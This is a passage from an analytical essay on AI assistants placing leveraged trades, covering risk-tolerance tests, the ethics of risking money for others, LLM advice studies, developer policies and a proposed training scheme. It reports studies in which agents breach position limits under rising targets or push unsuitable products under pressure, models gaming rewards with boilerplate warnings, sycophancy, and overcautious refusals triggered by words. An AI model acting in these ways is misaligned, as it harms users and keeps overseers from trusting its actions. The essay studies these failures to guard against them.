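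Economists often use lotteries instead. Charles Holt and Susan Laury (2002) gave people ten choices between a safer lottery, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. Someone who cared only about the average payout would take the safer lottery four times and then switch. Depending on the stakes, 56% to 81% of participants switched later, which indicates risk aversion, and 6% to 15% switched earlier.

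A risk tolerance test with small prizes may not show how much risk someone would take with their rent money. When Hans Binswanger (1980) offered farmers in India lotteries that sometimes paid more than a month's income, they became more cautious as the stakes rose. The same person can also give different answers when the test method changes. None of these tests measures capacity for loss, because a person with no savings can still choose the aggressive portfolio.

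### What ASIC found in 48 account-opening processes

A January 2026 review of CFD firms by the Australian regulator, ASIC, shows that such questions can work poorly. ASIC tested the account-opening processes of 48 firms. Most used a questionnaire to check whether the client belonged in the target market, followed by a multiple-choice quiz about CFDs.

Some questionnaires just asked clients to confirm that they were in the target market. Others covered several criteria in one yes-or-no question, or listed several objectives that suited CFD trading and a single catch-all answer for everything else. Some prompted clients towards a particular response or encouraged them to change one they had given, although ASIC points out that changing an answer doesn't change a client's circumstances.

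Firms also didn't treat any answer as disqualifying, so they opened accounts for people who were plainly outside the target market. Many had collected data on clients' income, savings and source of funds for anti-money-laundering checks, but didn't use it to assess whether CFDs suited those clients.

An assistant that asks "Is this a hedge, or money you can afford to lose?" makes two of the same mistakes, because it combines two questions and lets users certify their own capacity for loss. These mistakes matter less if users can trade regardless of their answer. But "What would you have to go without if you lost this?" would reveal more about capacity for loss and is harder to answer without thinking.

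After ASIC intervened, 44 firms improved their account-opening processes. Commonly, firms began rejecting applicants who gave certain answers about income, savings and experience, then either blocked them permanently or made them wait a long time before reapplying. Some firms now test whether clients can calculate the margin or the profit on a sample trade, and firms that limit attempts usually allow no more than two. ASIC also objected to how some firms defined their target market. In December 2025 it temporarily stopped the broker FXCM from selling CFDs to retail clients because FXCM's target market included people with only a medium appetite for risk.

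Once an account was open, most firms did little or no monitoring of the client's trading and losses. One exception had a dashboard, updated every two hours, that showed clients' losses as a share of the wealth they had reported when they joined. During the review, 42 firms introduced or improved monitoring. The changes included alerts that compare losses or deposits with a client's stated income and savings, and searches of clients' messages for words that suggest distress.

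ASIC reports what the firms changed but gives no figures on whether clients lost less as a result. A loss alert also comes too late for the renter, because a single bad trade could leave them unable to pay the rent. An assistant that knew the user's savings could make the same comparison before placing the order.

### Buchak's principle for taking risks on another's behalf

An assistant may know how much a user can afford to lose without knowing how much risk they want to take. This happens when a user asks for "some leverage" or gives it a standing mandate.

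The philosopher Lara Buchak has a formal way of describing such attitudes. In her theory, the value of a bet with two outcomes is

value = worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

where p is the chance of the better outcome and r(p) is the weight a person gives to that chance. Someone who cares only about averages sets r(p) = p. A more cautious person gives the better outcome less weight than its probability, for example r(p) = p², and a risk-inclined person gives it more, for example r(p) = √p.

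On the earlier assumptions, the 20x order has a 25% chance of gaining $5,000 before liquidation starts and a 75% chance of reaching liquidation first, with $1,667 lost. If the position closes completely at that point, and each dollar counts equally, the order has these values:

| Attitude to risk | Weight on the 25% chance | Value of the order |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious, r(p) = p² | 0.0625 | −$1,250 |
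| Neutral, r(p) = p | 0.25 | $0 |
| Risk-inclined, r(p) = √p | 0.5 | +$1,667 |

Three people could agree on every fact about bitcoin and still disagree about the trade. The theory also separates tolerance, which appears in r(p), from capacity, which affects how bad the worse outcome is. For the renter, losing $1,667 is much worse than it sounds, so the order could be a bad one even if the renter enjoys risk.

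Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, asks what to do for someone whose attitude is unknown. Suppose an acquaintance has hurt a shoulder, and the cause is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and help a pulled muscle slightly. Either choice is reasonable for oneself, but Buchak thinks you should apply ice to the acquaintance. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

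1. Reasonable people differ in how much weight they give to bad possibilities.
2. Someone who chooses for another person must be able to justify the choice to them, however it turns out.
3. A worse outcome needs a stronger justification than a better one.
4. No reasonable person could object that a choice was too risky if it would satisfy even the most cautious reasonable person.
5. So choose as the most cautious reasonable person would, unless you know the person's own attitude, in which case use that.

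"Reasonable" rules out extreme caution. If a pulled muscle were very unlikely, Buchak would apply heat.

The exception in the last step matters most for the example order, because someone who asks for 20x has shown a willingness to take that risk. The evidence is weaker for the first user, who may have misunderstood the leverage and be willing to take only a much smaller risk. Buchak also leaves open whether to defer to an unreasonable attitude to risk, and whether taking the risk is justified by the person's consent or by knowledge of their preferences. Her default is more relevant to a standing mandate, where it favours the lowest leverage that still does what the user asked for.

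### Whether caution is the safe mistake

The main objection is that caution can also harm people. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a financial planner who is more cautious than the client, which makes the client less likely to lose money but also less likely to make a large gain. They see no reason why losing future income should matter much less than losing money one already has. In their view, treating the second loss as much worse assumes the risk aversion that Buchak's principle is supposed to justify.

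*Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), a survey by the philosopher Johanna Thoma, says that Buchak doesn't explain why mistakes of caution are easier to excuse. That is a little unfair, because Buchak offers the third premise as an explanation. But anyone who thinks missed gains matter as much as losses will reject that premise too.

People don't consistently follow Buchak's principle either. Thoma cites a meta-analysis by Evan Polman and Kaiyang Wu (2020), which found that people are sometimes more cautious and sometimes less cautious when choosing for others than for themselves. Their choices for others also bore little relation to what they predicted those people would choose.

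Default caution is harder to justify for desperate users. Hecht (2021) argues in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices* that choosing a riskier option for someone else is sometimes permissible, and seems easier to justify when every option is bad. According to Thoma's survey, Hecht means gambles that might raise a person to a minimally decent life. A leveraged trade could be such a gamble for a renter who will be evicted without $10,000, but a renter who already has the month's rent would be risking a decent life to improve on it. The philosopher Julian Jonker argues instead that a person's vulnerability gives others a stronger reason to be cautious when they don't know that person's attitude to risk.

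This dispute matters mainly when an assistant can't ask the user. If the renter is online, asking what the money has to achieve is better than using any default. An assistant trading overnight under a mandate has to use a default, and low leverage is easier to correct in the morning than a liquidated position.

### Thoma's moral proxy problem

Buchak's principle is about one person choosing for another, but a developer who sets an assistant's default decides thousands of cases at once. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) asks whether an artificial agent should act as a proxy for its user or for the people who control many such agents, such as designers and regulators. She calls this the moral proxy problem.

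Thoma describes a rescue centre that can attend only one of two accidents. It can save one person for certain at the first, or go to the second for a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Many people would choose the certain rescue, and she considers that neither irrational nor immoral. But suppose a designer must set one rule for 100 such choices. Always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people, while always taking the chance saves 150 on average, with a less than 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Across that many choices, always choosing the certain rescue looks unreasonable.

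Her argument has three main premises. Artificial agents are not morally responsible, so they choose on a human's behalf. Reasonable people may be risk-averse in a single choice. Over enough independent choices, a risk-neutral rule (one that maximises the average result) almost certainly does better than a cautious one. On these premises, the right design depends on whom the agent acts for.

Thoma doesn't claim that agents should follow the designer's view. Doing so would give users agents that make choices they reject, and it would let companies or governments control decisions that individuals used to make. But following the user's view can lead to results that are almost certainly worse overall.

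### One bet and 10,000 users

Clatterbuck and colleagues mention a coin toss that pays $1,000 on heads and costs $750 on tails. The average gain is $125, but one user might accept the bet and another refuse it without either making a mistake.

Suppose a designer must decide whether an assistant should accept it for 10,000 users, each with a separate coin. The expected total gain is $1.25 million. The standard deviation of a single bet is $875, so that of the total is

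$875 × √10,000 = $87,500

The users would lose money as a group only if the result were more than 14 standard deviations below average, which would practically never happen. A designer who looked only at the total would accept the bet for everyone.

But about 5,000 users would still lose $750 each, and the winners wouldn't compensate them. Buchak's work on distribution suggests that a person may accept a worse result in one possible future for a better result in another, but that nobody else is free to trade one person's losses for another person's gains. Maximizing the total across people is a natural aim for a rescue service, but a strange one for an assistant that each user connected to manage their own money.

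Gains and losses do offset each other if one person takes the bet 100 times, and the chance of finishing behind is only about 7%. But that person needs enough money to keep betting through a run of losses. A user with $750 could lose it all on the first toss, so capacity for loss also determines who can benefit from repeated bets.

### When every user depends on the same price

Thoma assumes that the repeated choices are independent. If a single coin instead decided all 10,000 bets, the users would together either gain $10 million or lose $7.5 million, with equal probability. The average gain would still be $125 per user, but spreading the bet over more users would not reduce the risk at all.

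Most cases lie in between. If ρ is the correlation between any two users' results, n users carry as much risk per person as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent bets would. The table applies this to the 10,000 coin tosses.

| Correlation between users | Equivalent number of independent bets | Standard deviation of the average result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | $9 |
| 0.01 | 99 | $88 |
| 0.1 | 10 | $277 |
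| 1 | 1 | $875 |

If 10,000 users open the example position at the same moment, the correlation between their results is close to 1, because they all lose money when bitcoin falls. Spreading the orders over time restores some of the benefit of diversification. Forty orders a day for 250 days, each closed within a day, would amount to roughly 250 independent bets if price changes on different days were unrelated.

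Even then, pooling wouldn't help justify the order. The coin toss makes money on average, but the example order loses about $130 on average after a day's fees and funding. Adding more independent orders makes it more certain that users will lose money overall.

A designer who is risk-neutral about money would also turn down the hedger's order, which has the same costs. The hedger is paying for protection, and the designer can see its value only by looking at the hedger's other position. The same goes for the renter's loss, which does more damage than its dollar amount shows. Thoma's risk neutrality applies to value rather than money, so it can allow for both, but only if the designer considers each user's circumstances.

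The designer's view is still useful because leveraged orders can affect each other. LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021), a short version of Thoma's argument, separates choices that interact, such as the driving styles of self-driving cars, from independent ones. Ten thousand example positions add up to $1 billion of exposure. If they all opened at the same price on an exchange with Coinbase's margin policy, a fall of 1.67% would trigger about $333 million of forced sales, which could push the price down further. A developer whose model suggests the same trade to thousands of people should take this effect into account, even though a single user can ignore it.

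### Proxies, tools and guardrails

Clatterbuck and colleagues, whose work OpenAI funded, describe two ways to design an agent. A proxy copies its user's attitude to risk, much as a good representative would. With an off-the-shelf tool, the developer chooses the attitude to risk, and users pick from a menu, as they do with pension funds.

The choice between a proxy and a tool depends partly on why risk attitudes matter. Suppose an assistant with a standing mandate from a cautious user takes a 20x leveraged position and makes a profit. If the user was cautious only to protect their money, they have lost nothing. If they also valued not having their savings at risk, the assistant harmed them despite the profit. A proxy suits the second kind of user better, while a well-designed tool may be enough for the first.

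They argue that developers may limit the risks an agent takes, even when it is acting as a proxy. Their argument has three premises:

1. What an agent does is partly the work of the developer who designed and supervises it.
2. Whether its actions are acceptable depends partly on its attitude to risk.
3. Developers owe their users reasonable care to avoid foreseeable harm.

One design they consider is deference with guardrails, in which the agent follows the user's attitude to risk unless it is unreasonable. Their example of a doubtful product is a financial assistant that puts everything into lottery tickets or trendy crypto coins. They compare the developer to a financial adviser, who can't stop a client from putting all their savings into crypto but doesn't have to help.

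The main difficulty is who decides what counts as unreasonable. Clatterbuck and colleagues accept that a developer's attitude to risk will affect that judgment, and they give no general test for recklessness. A developer may fear a news story about an evicted renter far more than complaints from a hundred hedgers about blocked orders, and so set strict limits.

A guardrail based on attitudes to risk would also treat the renter the same as a millionaire who is equally willing to bet $5,000 at 20x. A better trigger for a warning is the size of the possible loss relative to the money the user can spare.

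Clatterbuck and colleagues also warn developers against using approval to shift responsibility to the user. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. The system alerted the test driver 0.2 seconds before impact, and prosecutors charged only the driver. A user has more time to read an approval screen for a trade, but someone who has approved fifty trades may accept the next without reading it. For agents with more freedom, Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that after a bad result, the agent tell the user how likely that outcome had been and ask whether to keep making decisions like it.

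### What the assistant knows and may use

An assistant needs to know something about a user's means to compare them with a possible loss. One connected to Robinhood can read balances, positions and past transactions in all the customer's accounts there, but Robinhood has the same records. The assistant may also have information from its conversation with the user, including earlier conversations if the user has allowed it to remember them.

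Suppose a user told their AI assistant in March that they had lost their job. Since then, their Robinhood balance has fallen from $12,000 to $5,000, and their order history shows three losing trades, each larger than the one before. These facts suggest that the $5,000 is the last of their savings and that they are chasing losses. The broker can see the balance and trades, but may still have their old salary on file.

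The same evidence fits someone who found a new job in April and moved $7,000 to a bank. The assistant can't see accounts at other firms unless the user connects them, so it could also miss the hedger's short position. Although it is better informed than the broker in some respects, it has good reason to ask the user rather than assume the answer.

Access on this scale reduces customers' privacy. Under Robinhood's terms, customers bear the risk of what an outside AI provider does with their data, which includes account numbers and watchlists as well as balances. A suitability check needs much less data. For example, the broker could answer only yes or no when asked whether a $5,000 loss would exceed a tenth of the customer's balances.

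Using information from conversations raises a different problem, which is privacy. Helen Nissenbaum argued in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) that privacy depends on whether information flows in a way that fits the setting where it was shared. If the renter mentions the rent while discussing the $5,000, a warning that refers to the rent fits that setting. But a user who described a gambling problem while looking for support might feel betrayed if the assistant cited it months later as a reason to block a trade.

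Saying nothing would also be a mistake, because a friend who knew about the gambling would probably mention it. The assistant could say what it remembers, ask whether this order is part of the same problem, and accept the answer if the user says no. Refusing the order because of the old conversation would turn something the user shared in confidence into a restriction they never agreed to. The fourth user is different because they asked the assistant to use what it knew to stop them.

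The best time to settle this is when the user first mentions the problem. The assistant could ask, "Do you want me to bring this up if you start placing trades?" If the user says yes, the assistant has permission to raise it, and the user could also ask it to delay or block such trades. If the user says no, the assistant should respect that but still give the ordinary warning about the size of the possible loss.

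In either case, the assistant shouldn't pass the information to the broker without the user's consent. A broker could use it to protect the customer, but could also use it to encourage more trading, because people who chase their losses trade often and pay a lot in fees. A broker that runs its own assistant already has the conversation, and would need to keep it from the staff and systems that promote trading.

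## How well models judge suitability and how they could be trained

To warn the renter without delaying the hedger, an assistant has to work out which facts about a user matter and notice when one is missing. Researchers tested language models on related judgements several times in 2026, but mostly on advice about a whole portfolio. Tests of leveraged orders that users place for themselves, or of replies to users who have disclosed a gambling problem, are hard to find, so the evidence on the example order is indirect.

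### Advice that follows stated risk tolerance

Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, measured which facts about a client drive a model's advice. They invented 1,000 clients whose age, income, savings, debts, risk tolerance and other characteristics varied almost independently. Among real people, age and savings tend to rise together, which makes it hard to tell which one a model has responded to. Four OpenAI models then divided each client's money among 20 products, from savings accounts to cryptocurrency.

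To find out what drove the results, Ross and Lo fitted surrogate models. A surrogate is a simpler statistical model that predicts the language model's output, such as the share it puts in equities, from the client's characteristics. If the surrogate predicts well for clients it was not fitted on, it gives a fair description of how the language model behaves. Ross and Lo then worked out how much each characteristic contributed to the predictions, scaled the contributions to add up to one, and summed their squares:

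FC = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²

Feature concentration (FC) is the sum of the characteristics' squared weights. It would be 0.1 if ten characteristics contributed equally (10 × 0.1²) and 1 if one characteristic had all the weight. For GPT-4o's equity share, FC was 0.78, almost all of it from stated risk tolerance, which had 88% of the weight (0.88² ≈ 0.77).

Ross and Lo report that risk tolerance had a weight of 57% to 88% in most models, while GPT-5.4's weights were less concentrated. For equities, the figure was 88% for GPT-4o, 69% for GPT-5.4 Nano, 55% for GPT-5.4 and 54% for GPT-5.4 Mini. Income had very little weight, which is a bad sign for the renter, who is willing to take a risk but can't afford to lose. GPT-5.4 did better on cash, where the client's liquid assets had the most weight. When Ross and Lo required the models to search the web first, portfolios became more diversified, but three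 of the four models also gave different clients more similar portfolios.

A high FC is a reason to look more closely at a model, but it doesn't prove bad judgement. Stated tolerance arguably ought to matter most when someone decides how much to hold in shares. Average weights can also hide how a model treats a small group of clients. A model that followed stated tolerance for everyone except clients with no savings would protect the renter well, but its FC would still be high because the exception would apply to few of the 1,000 clients.

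Models may also favor a particular level of risk. Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, had three older models each answer Charles Schwab's risk questionnaire 100 times as an individual investor. GPT-4o scored as moderately aggressive, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 as moderate. Such a tendency could affect how much leverage an assistant chooses when a user asks for "some leverage", though the study did not test this.

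They also told the models what kind of person to imagine. GPT-4o's average risk score was 13 for someone with below-average wealth and 30 for someone with above-average wealth. The score is meant to measure risk tolerance, so the model was partly inferring willingness to take risks from wealth. That may be reasonable for people in general, but it would be wrong about a renter who is eager to trade at 20x leverage.

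### The same household, two years apart

Relying heavily on stated risk tolerance is a bigger problem if people's answers change over time. Respondents to the US Survey of Consumer Finances chose one of four answers to describe their willingness to take financial risks in 2007 and again in 2009, and 41% changed their answer.

*Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) gave seven recent models the details of 800 of these households, once with the 2007 answer and once with the 2009 answer, and changed nothing else. The share of savings that the models recommended putting in stocks moved by 10 to 16 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Among households whose answer had changed, it moved by 24 to 35 points. Sending an identical prompt twice moved it by about 4 points at most, so randomness explains little of the difference. The swings were about twice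 as large for people under 40 as for those aged 60 and over.

Some movement is right, since a person's attitude should affect the advice. To estimate how much, Bakshi and colleagues used a standard result from the theory of psychological tests, which treats each answer as a true attitude plus noise. The best estimate of the attitude is then

estimate = m + λ(x − m), with λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

Here x is the person's answer, and m is the answer their age, income, wealth and other facts would predict. ρ is the answer's reliability, measured by the correlation between answers in the two years (0.47), and R² is the share of the variation in answers that the facts explain (0.21). This gives λ = 0.26 / 0.79, or 0.33. Suppose the answers run from 1 (no risk) to 4 (substantial risk), and someone whose circumstances predict a 2 answers 4. An adviser should move the estimate only a third of the way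 from the prediction to the answer, which gives 2 + 0.33 × 2, or about 2.7.

By this standard, the models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as it should have. This figure treats the changes between the two surveys as noise, but a financial crisis fell between them, so some people had good reason to change their minds. If the true reliability were 0.8, the advice of six models would still move 30% to 50% too much, while Claude Sonnet 5.5's would be about right. The calculation also assumes that the advice a model gives when told the answer is very reliable reflects its real view of how attitude should affect a portfolio.

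Telling the models that clients' answers were unreliable also led them to advise clients who had said they would take no risk at all to put 22% in stocks, up from 4%. If a client meant that answer, the advice overrides a clear instruction.

Asking the client about a changed answer worked much better than the warning about unreliable answers. In a scripted test with 200 of the households, the client's new answer was one level away from the previous one. The advice moved by 33.5 points on average when the adviser didn't ask about the change, but by only 1.9 points when the adviser asked and the client said the new answer was a mistake. When the client said the change was deliberate, the models followed it in full. The warning reduced the 33.5-point shift only to 17.8 points, and it halved the response to deliberate changes.

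This is good evidence that models can use a clear reply. But Bakshi and colleagues supplied the question and wrote the replies, so the test doesn't show whether a model would ask when it needed to. A renter in a hurry is also more likely to type "yeah it's fine" than to explain how they will pay the rent.

### From advice to decisions and orders

Advice can read well and still lead people to bad decisions. *ShijianBench* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure the effects of advice on simulated investors, whose behaviour it matches to that of 7,199 real users in the Chinese fund market. Each investor can consult an adviser and then buy, sell or hold in a simulation that uses historical fund returns from 2021 to 2026. The total score combines the investor's results, the value to the business and the quality of the advice. It drops to zero if the adviser fails a compliance check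 for promises of guaranteed returns, understated risks, unsuitable encouragement to trade, fabrication and recommendations that conflict with the investor's constraints.

Every adviser passed the check, including two that gave only neutral information or generic cautions, so the check does not identify which of them judges suitability best. The scores below are for the three leading language models and a program that applied fixed suitability and risk rules to the same client profiles.

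| Adviser | Investor's results | Quality of advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 64.1 | 81.0 | 63.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.1 | 76.7 | 62.7 |
| GPT-5 | 64.1 | 68.2 | 61.8 |
| Fixed rules | 64.9 | 56.3 | 61.1 |

The fixed rules did slightly better for investors, although their advice scored much lower for quality. The gap was less than one point in a simulation, so it is probably a tie. Language models also played the investors, so the result may not hold for real people. It is odd to reward an adviser for value to the business, given the conflict of interest between a platform and its customers.

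*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) studies a situation closer to the example order because its agents act through tools. In each of the 828 cases, an agent has a job, such as portfolio manager or financial adviser, and a rule it must not break. The pressure to break the rule comes from the agent's own performance target, from the user, or from someone else, such as a manager or client.

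In the suitability cases, the agent might work for a firm that is 12% behind its sales target and counts risky products double toward it. The agent breaks the rule if it recommends something above the client's stated risk tolerance. Seven of the eight models never did this when they had only a target to meet or when the user asked them to. When someone else in the scenario pushed for it, four of those seven did it in 6% to 21% of decisions. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, did it in 81% of decisions when the user asked and 88% when someone else pushed.

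These results are fairly reassuring about a firm that tries to use an agent against its clients. In the renter's case, however, the person pressing for the trade is the one it would harm. A model that won't sell a risky product to someone else may still place whatever order its own user types. Coinbase's trial was closer to that situation, but Coinbase did not vary the user's circumstances. In that trial, ChatGPT placed an order in one turn, while Claude asked for confirmation.

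Tests of models as portfolio managers give more reason to worry about standing mandates. No model exceeded a limit on position size when the user asked it to, but two did so in more than 90% of decisions when they had only a return target. In runs of 30 periods, Ling and colleagues raised the target every ten periods. All eight models stayed within the limit at first. Once no permitted trade could meet the target, the average violation rate rose to 87.5%. It stayed at zero in matching runs where the target did not rise. A user who tells an agent to "make 10% this month" may take on more risk than one who asks for a risky trade outright.

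### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which OpenAI published with the February 2025 version, says that models should "empower users to make their own best decisions" and give critical feedback when appropriate. The October 2025 version tells the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals and to "ask clarifying questions as appropriate" (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that an agent also has to fill in details the user left out while controlling its effects on the real world. If a user asks for "some leverage", this guidance favours asking a clarifying question or choosing a low leverage ratio.

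OpenAI updated the Spec in August 2026. The changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mainly concern teenagers, false premises and honesty about a model's limits, so the Spec's approach to autonomy probably still stands. That approach broadly fits a policy of warning the renter, asking once and following the answer.

OpenAI's rules for customers fit that policy less well. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, include the sentence "People should be able to make decisions about their lives and their communities." Under the same heading, OpenAI prohibits "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review" and lists financial activities among those areas. The October 2025 version mentioned only high-stakes decisions, while the new one also names actions and transactions.

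OpenAI does not say whether the user's own approval counts as the human review its rule requires. If it does, the user can satisfy the rule with one click, and the rule adds no protection. If it doesn't, someone else would have to look at each leveraged trade, and the user would no longer fully control the decision. An agent that trades overnight without approval seems to break the rule either way, at least if the trades are large enough to count as high-stakes. It is unclear how this applies to Robinhood's in-app agents, which run partly on OpenAI's models and let customers switch approval off. OpenAI can grant exceptions to particular partners.

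The same policies ban real-money gambling, so an assistant that follows them can't bet $10 on a football match but may be able to place the example order. The law often makes the same distinction, but concern for the user's wellbeing would not justify it.

OpenAI also bars customers from building tools that give tailored advice requiring a licence unless a licensed professional is involved. Anthropic made a similar revision in August 2025, emphasising human oversight in finance, according to Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*. Like the legal rules on recommendations, these policies give a business a reason to keep replies generic, and a generic reply wouldn't mention the rent.

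In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to care about users' long-term wellbeing and to respect their right to make decisions about their own lives. When a lawful activity endangers only the user, Claude should weigh the user's wellbeing against their autonomy and generally lean towards autonomy. For a renter who lives alone, this suggests that Claude should warn the user and then execute the trade.

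Developers have moved quickly towards letting agents handle money. OpenAI trained its first browser agent, Operator, launched in January 2025, to decline banking transactions. By mid-2026, customers could connect ChatGPT to Coinbase and buy crypto.

### Training on pairs of cases

General principles don't specify what a model should do with an order at 20x leverage, so a developer who wants more predictable behaviour could train the model on such decisions. The parts of the method below are fairly standard, but none of the studies above trained a model this way, and it is uncertain how well it would work for leveraged orders.

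The developer begins with a written policy that is specific enough for two people to apply in the same way. The middle course described earlier might become:

> Before opening a position above 5x, state the price at which liquidation starts and the most the user could lose. If the user has said they need the money for essential costs, mention this, ask once whether to go ahead, and follow the answer. If the user has shown that they understand the risk and can afford the loss, place the order first and report the figures afterwards. Do not refuse a lawful trade because it seems unwise. If the user has set a limit on their own trading, keep to it until it ends.

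In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), OpenAI trained models to reason about the text of its safety rules before answering. It reported fewer harmful answers and fewer needless refusals.

Next, the developer writes cases in pairs that differ in one relevant fact. Suppose two users have both asked how 20x leverage works and correctly repeated that a 5% fall could cost them everything. One then adds, "The $5,000 in my account is for next month's rent." The other adds, "The $5,000 in my account is spare, because next month's rent is already paid." Both send the example order. Under the policy, the assistant should check with the first user before placing the order and place the second user's order at once. Both messages contain the word "rent", so the model can't get the pair right just by detecting that word.

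Other pairs should change a fact that doesn't affect suitability. If one user is called Maria and the other Mark, the assistant should treat them alike.

The developer will need thousands of pairs and can use a language model to draft them. Ling and colleagues built their test cases in a similar way. One model wrote the cases, another scored them against a 16-point rubric, and the researchers reviewed those that passed.

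The model in training then handles each case several times in a simulated brokerage account. Software can grade its actions by checking whether it placed the order, for how much, and whether it waited for the user's answer. Wording is harder to grade, and a second model usually does it using a list of criteria, such as whether the reply stated the loss in dollars. In Ling and colleagues' study, the model that judged wording agreed with human labels 89% of the time overall, but only 77% of the time on whether an agent had played down bad news, mostly because it missed such cases. People should therefore check a larger sample of the grades on that criterion, since the training should prevent soothing descriptions of liquidation.

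A scoring rule, or reward, turns the grades into numbers. The training algorithm then makes responses that score above average for their case more likely. The scores below are illustrative, and the best possible score is zero.

| Response | The $5,000 is for rent | The $5,000 is spare |
|---|---|---|
| Place the order, then report the figures | −10 | 0 |
| State the possible loss, ask once, follow the answer | 0 | −1 |
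| Refuse | −4 | −4 |

On these pairs, a model that distinguishes the two users would average 0, one that always asks would average −0.5, one that always refuses −4, and one that always places the order −5. The reward therefore penalises needless questions much less than careless execution or needless refusal.

The scores also determine when an unsure model should ask. If the model puts the probability that the user needs the money at *q*, placing the order loses 10*q* points on average and asking loses 1 − *q*. Asking is better when *q* is above 1/11, or about 9%. With the earlier estimates in dollars, the threshold would be about 0.5% in normal conditions and 13% in a fast market. A careful developer would vary the penalties with the size of the order and the speed of the market.

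Choosing these numbers is also a moral judgment. Someone who thinks the assistant should refuse the renter would raise the −4 in the first column to 0 and lower the score for asking, and the same training method would then produce a paternalistic assistant.

The frequency of each kind of case also matters. If only 2% of the training cases involved money the user needed, a model that always placed the order would average −0.2, better than the −0.98 for always asking, so it could score well while ignoring what users say about rent. Presenting the cases in balanced pairs removes most of this incentive, even though few real orders may come from people in the renter's position.

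Finally, the developer tests the model on unseen cases, which should differ from the training cases in more than wording. If the training covers rent and school fees, the tests could use a car repair or a debt to a brother, and could replace the bitcoin future with an option or a CFD. A useful measure is the share of pairs in which the model handles both cases correctly, because a model that asks everyone would get half of the individual cases right but none of the pairs.

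The developer should also report refusals and failures to act separately, because an assistant could look safe by failing to place orders that it should have placed. When a user asked for an illegally low wage in one of Ling and colleagues' tests, the model GLM-5 took no action in 71% of cases. Its violation rate was 57% when it acted. Across all cases, the rate was 17% if inaction counts as compliance and 88% if it counts as a violation.

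### How the training can go wrong

If training rewards a model for naming the liquidation price, the model may learn to attach the same warning to every order, because that is the easiest way to earn the reward. Users would soon skip the warning, much as people in the Canadian experiment ticked a box and opened the account anyway. It would help to score the reply by its effect, which the developer can test by asking volunteers who have read it what a 5% fall would cost.

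The model may also learn to react to single words. Paul Röttger and colleagues built *XSTest* (2023) around harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process, because some models refused to answer them. A trading assistant might similarly question a landlord who mentions rent coming in, or a fund manager who jokes about gambling on interest rates. It might also miss a renter who writes only, "I owe this to Dave on the 1st." Pairs help only if their phrasing varies widely.

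Training models not to give in to insistent users is harder. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that assistants often gave up correct answers when users challenged them. Human raters sometimes preferred a well-written reply that agreed with them to a correct one, so training on their ratings can make the problem worse. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too agreeable. The company said a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

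The developer can't fix this by teaching the assistant to stand firm, because under the policy it should sometimes give way. If a user replies, "Just do it, it's my money," the assistant should place the order for the renter who has understood the warning, but not yet for someone who still thinks a 5% fall would cost $250, or for the user who asked to be stopped after losses. The training cases need to include this reply in all three situations, so that the model learns to look at what the user is insisting on.

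A broker that trains its own assistant could undo much of this work by rewarding it for completed trades, which could have the same effect as the rising targets in Ling and colleagues' tests.

### Learned judgement and fixed limits

A broker's own software can also reject any order that breaks set limits, regardless of the model's output. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, examined AI systems for trading options and found that, of the 22 that can place orders, 10 enforce a limit outside the model before the trade and only four calculate the largest possible loss and enforce a cap on it.

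*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) compared software limits with a written reminder. Claude models acted as market makers in a simulated market, offering to buy and sell at the same time. Sometimes a model accidentally traded with itself, which market rules restrict because it can create a false impression of activity. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did this in 10 of 30 sessions without any safeguard and in 2 of 30 with a one-sentence reminder about conduct. It never did so with the software limits, which rejected every order that would have caused a self-trade.

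The limits also reduced Sonnet's completed two-way trading by about 15%. Most of that reduction was probably avoidable. The software rejected 89 orders, of which 63 broke a separate rule on how many prices the model could quote at once and only 16 would have traded against the model's own orders. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model that rarely traded with itself, completed fewer trades after reading the reminder, with no detectable benefit. A reminder is a much weaker measure than training, so the comparison doesn't show how well a trained model would do.

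It is easy to write software that detects users trading with themselves, but not software that detects when they need the money for rent. A 2x cap on leverage would stop all four example orders. A rule against risking more than a tenth of the account would stop the renter, but it would also stop a hedger who had sent only $5,000 to that exchange. In *ShijianBench*, fixed rules matched the best language models on investor results, but those rules used each client's profile, and a broker's server usually has no record that a client needs the money for rent.

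Even a well-trained assistant would make many mistakes when handling many orders. Suppose users place 10,000 highly leveraged orders a day, and 200 of them involve money the user needs. If the assistant recognises 95% of those and needlessly questions 3% of the rest, it will miss 10 orders a day and needlessly question 294. A developer's update could also change both rates overnight without changing the broker's limit.

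Fixed limits are most useful for standing mandates, where nobody is there to answer a question and a profit target can lead an agent to take more risk. If the broker enforced the 3x cap and $500 maximum loss suggested earlier, the agent couldn't exceed them even if it decided that the target required 20x leverage. The assistant could be allowed to tighten such limits during a conversation but not loosen them.

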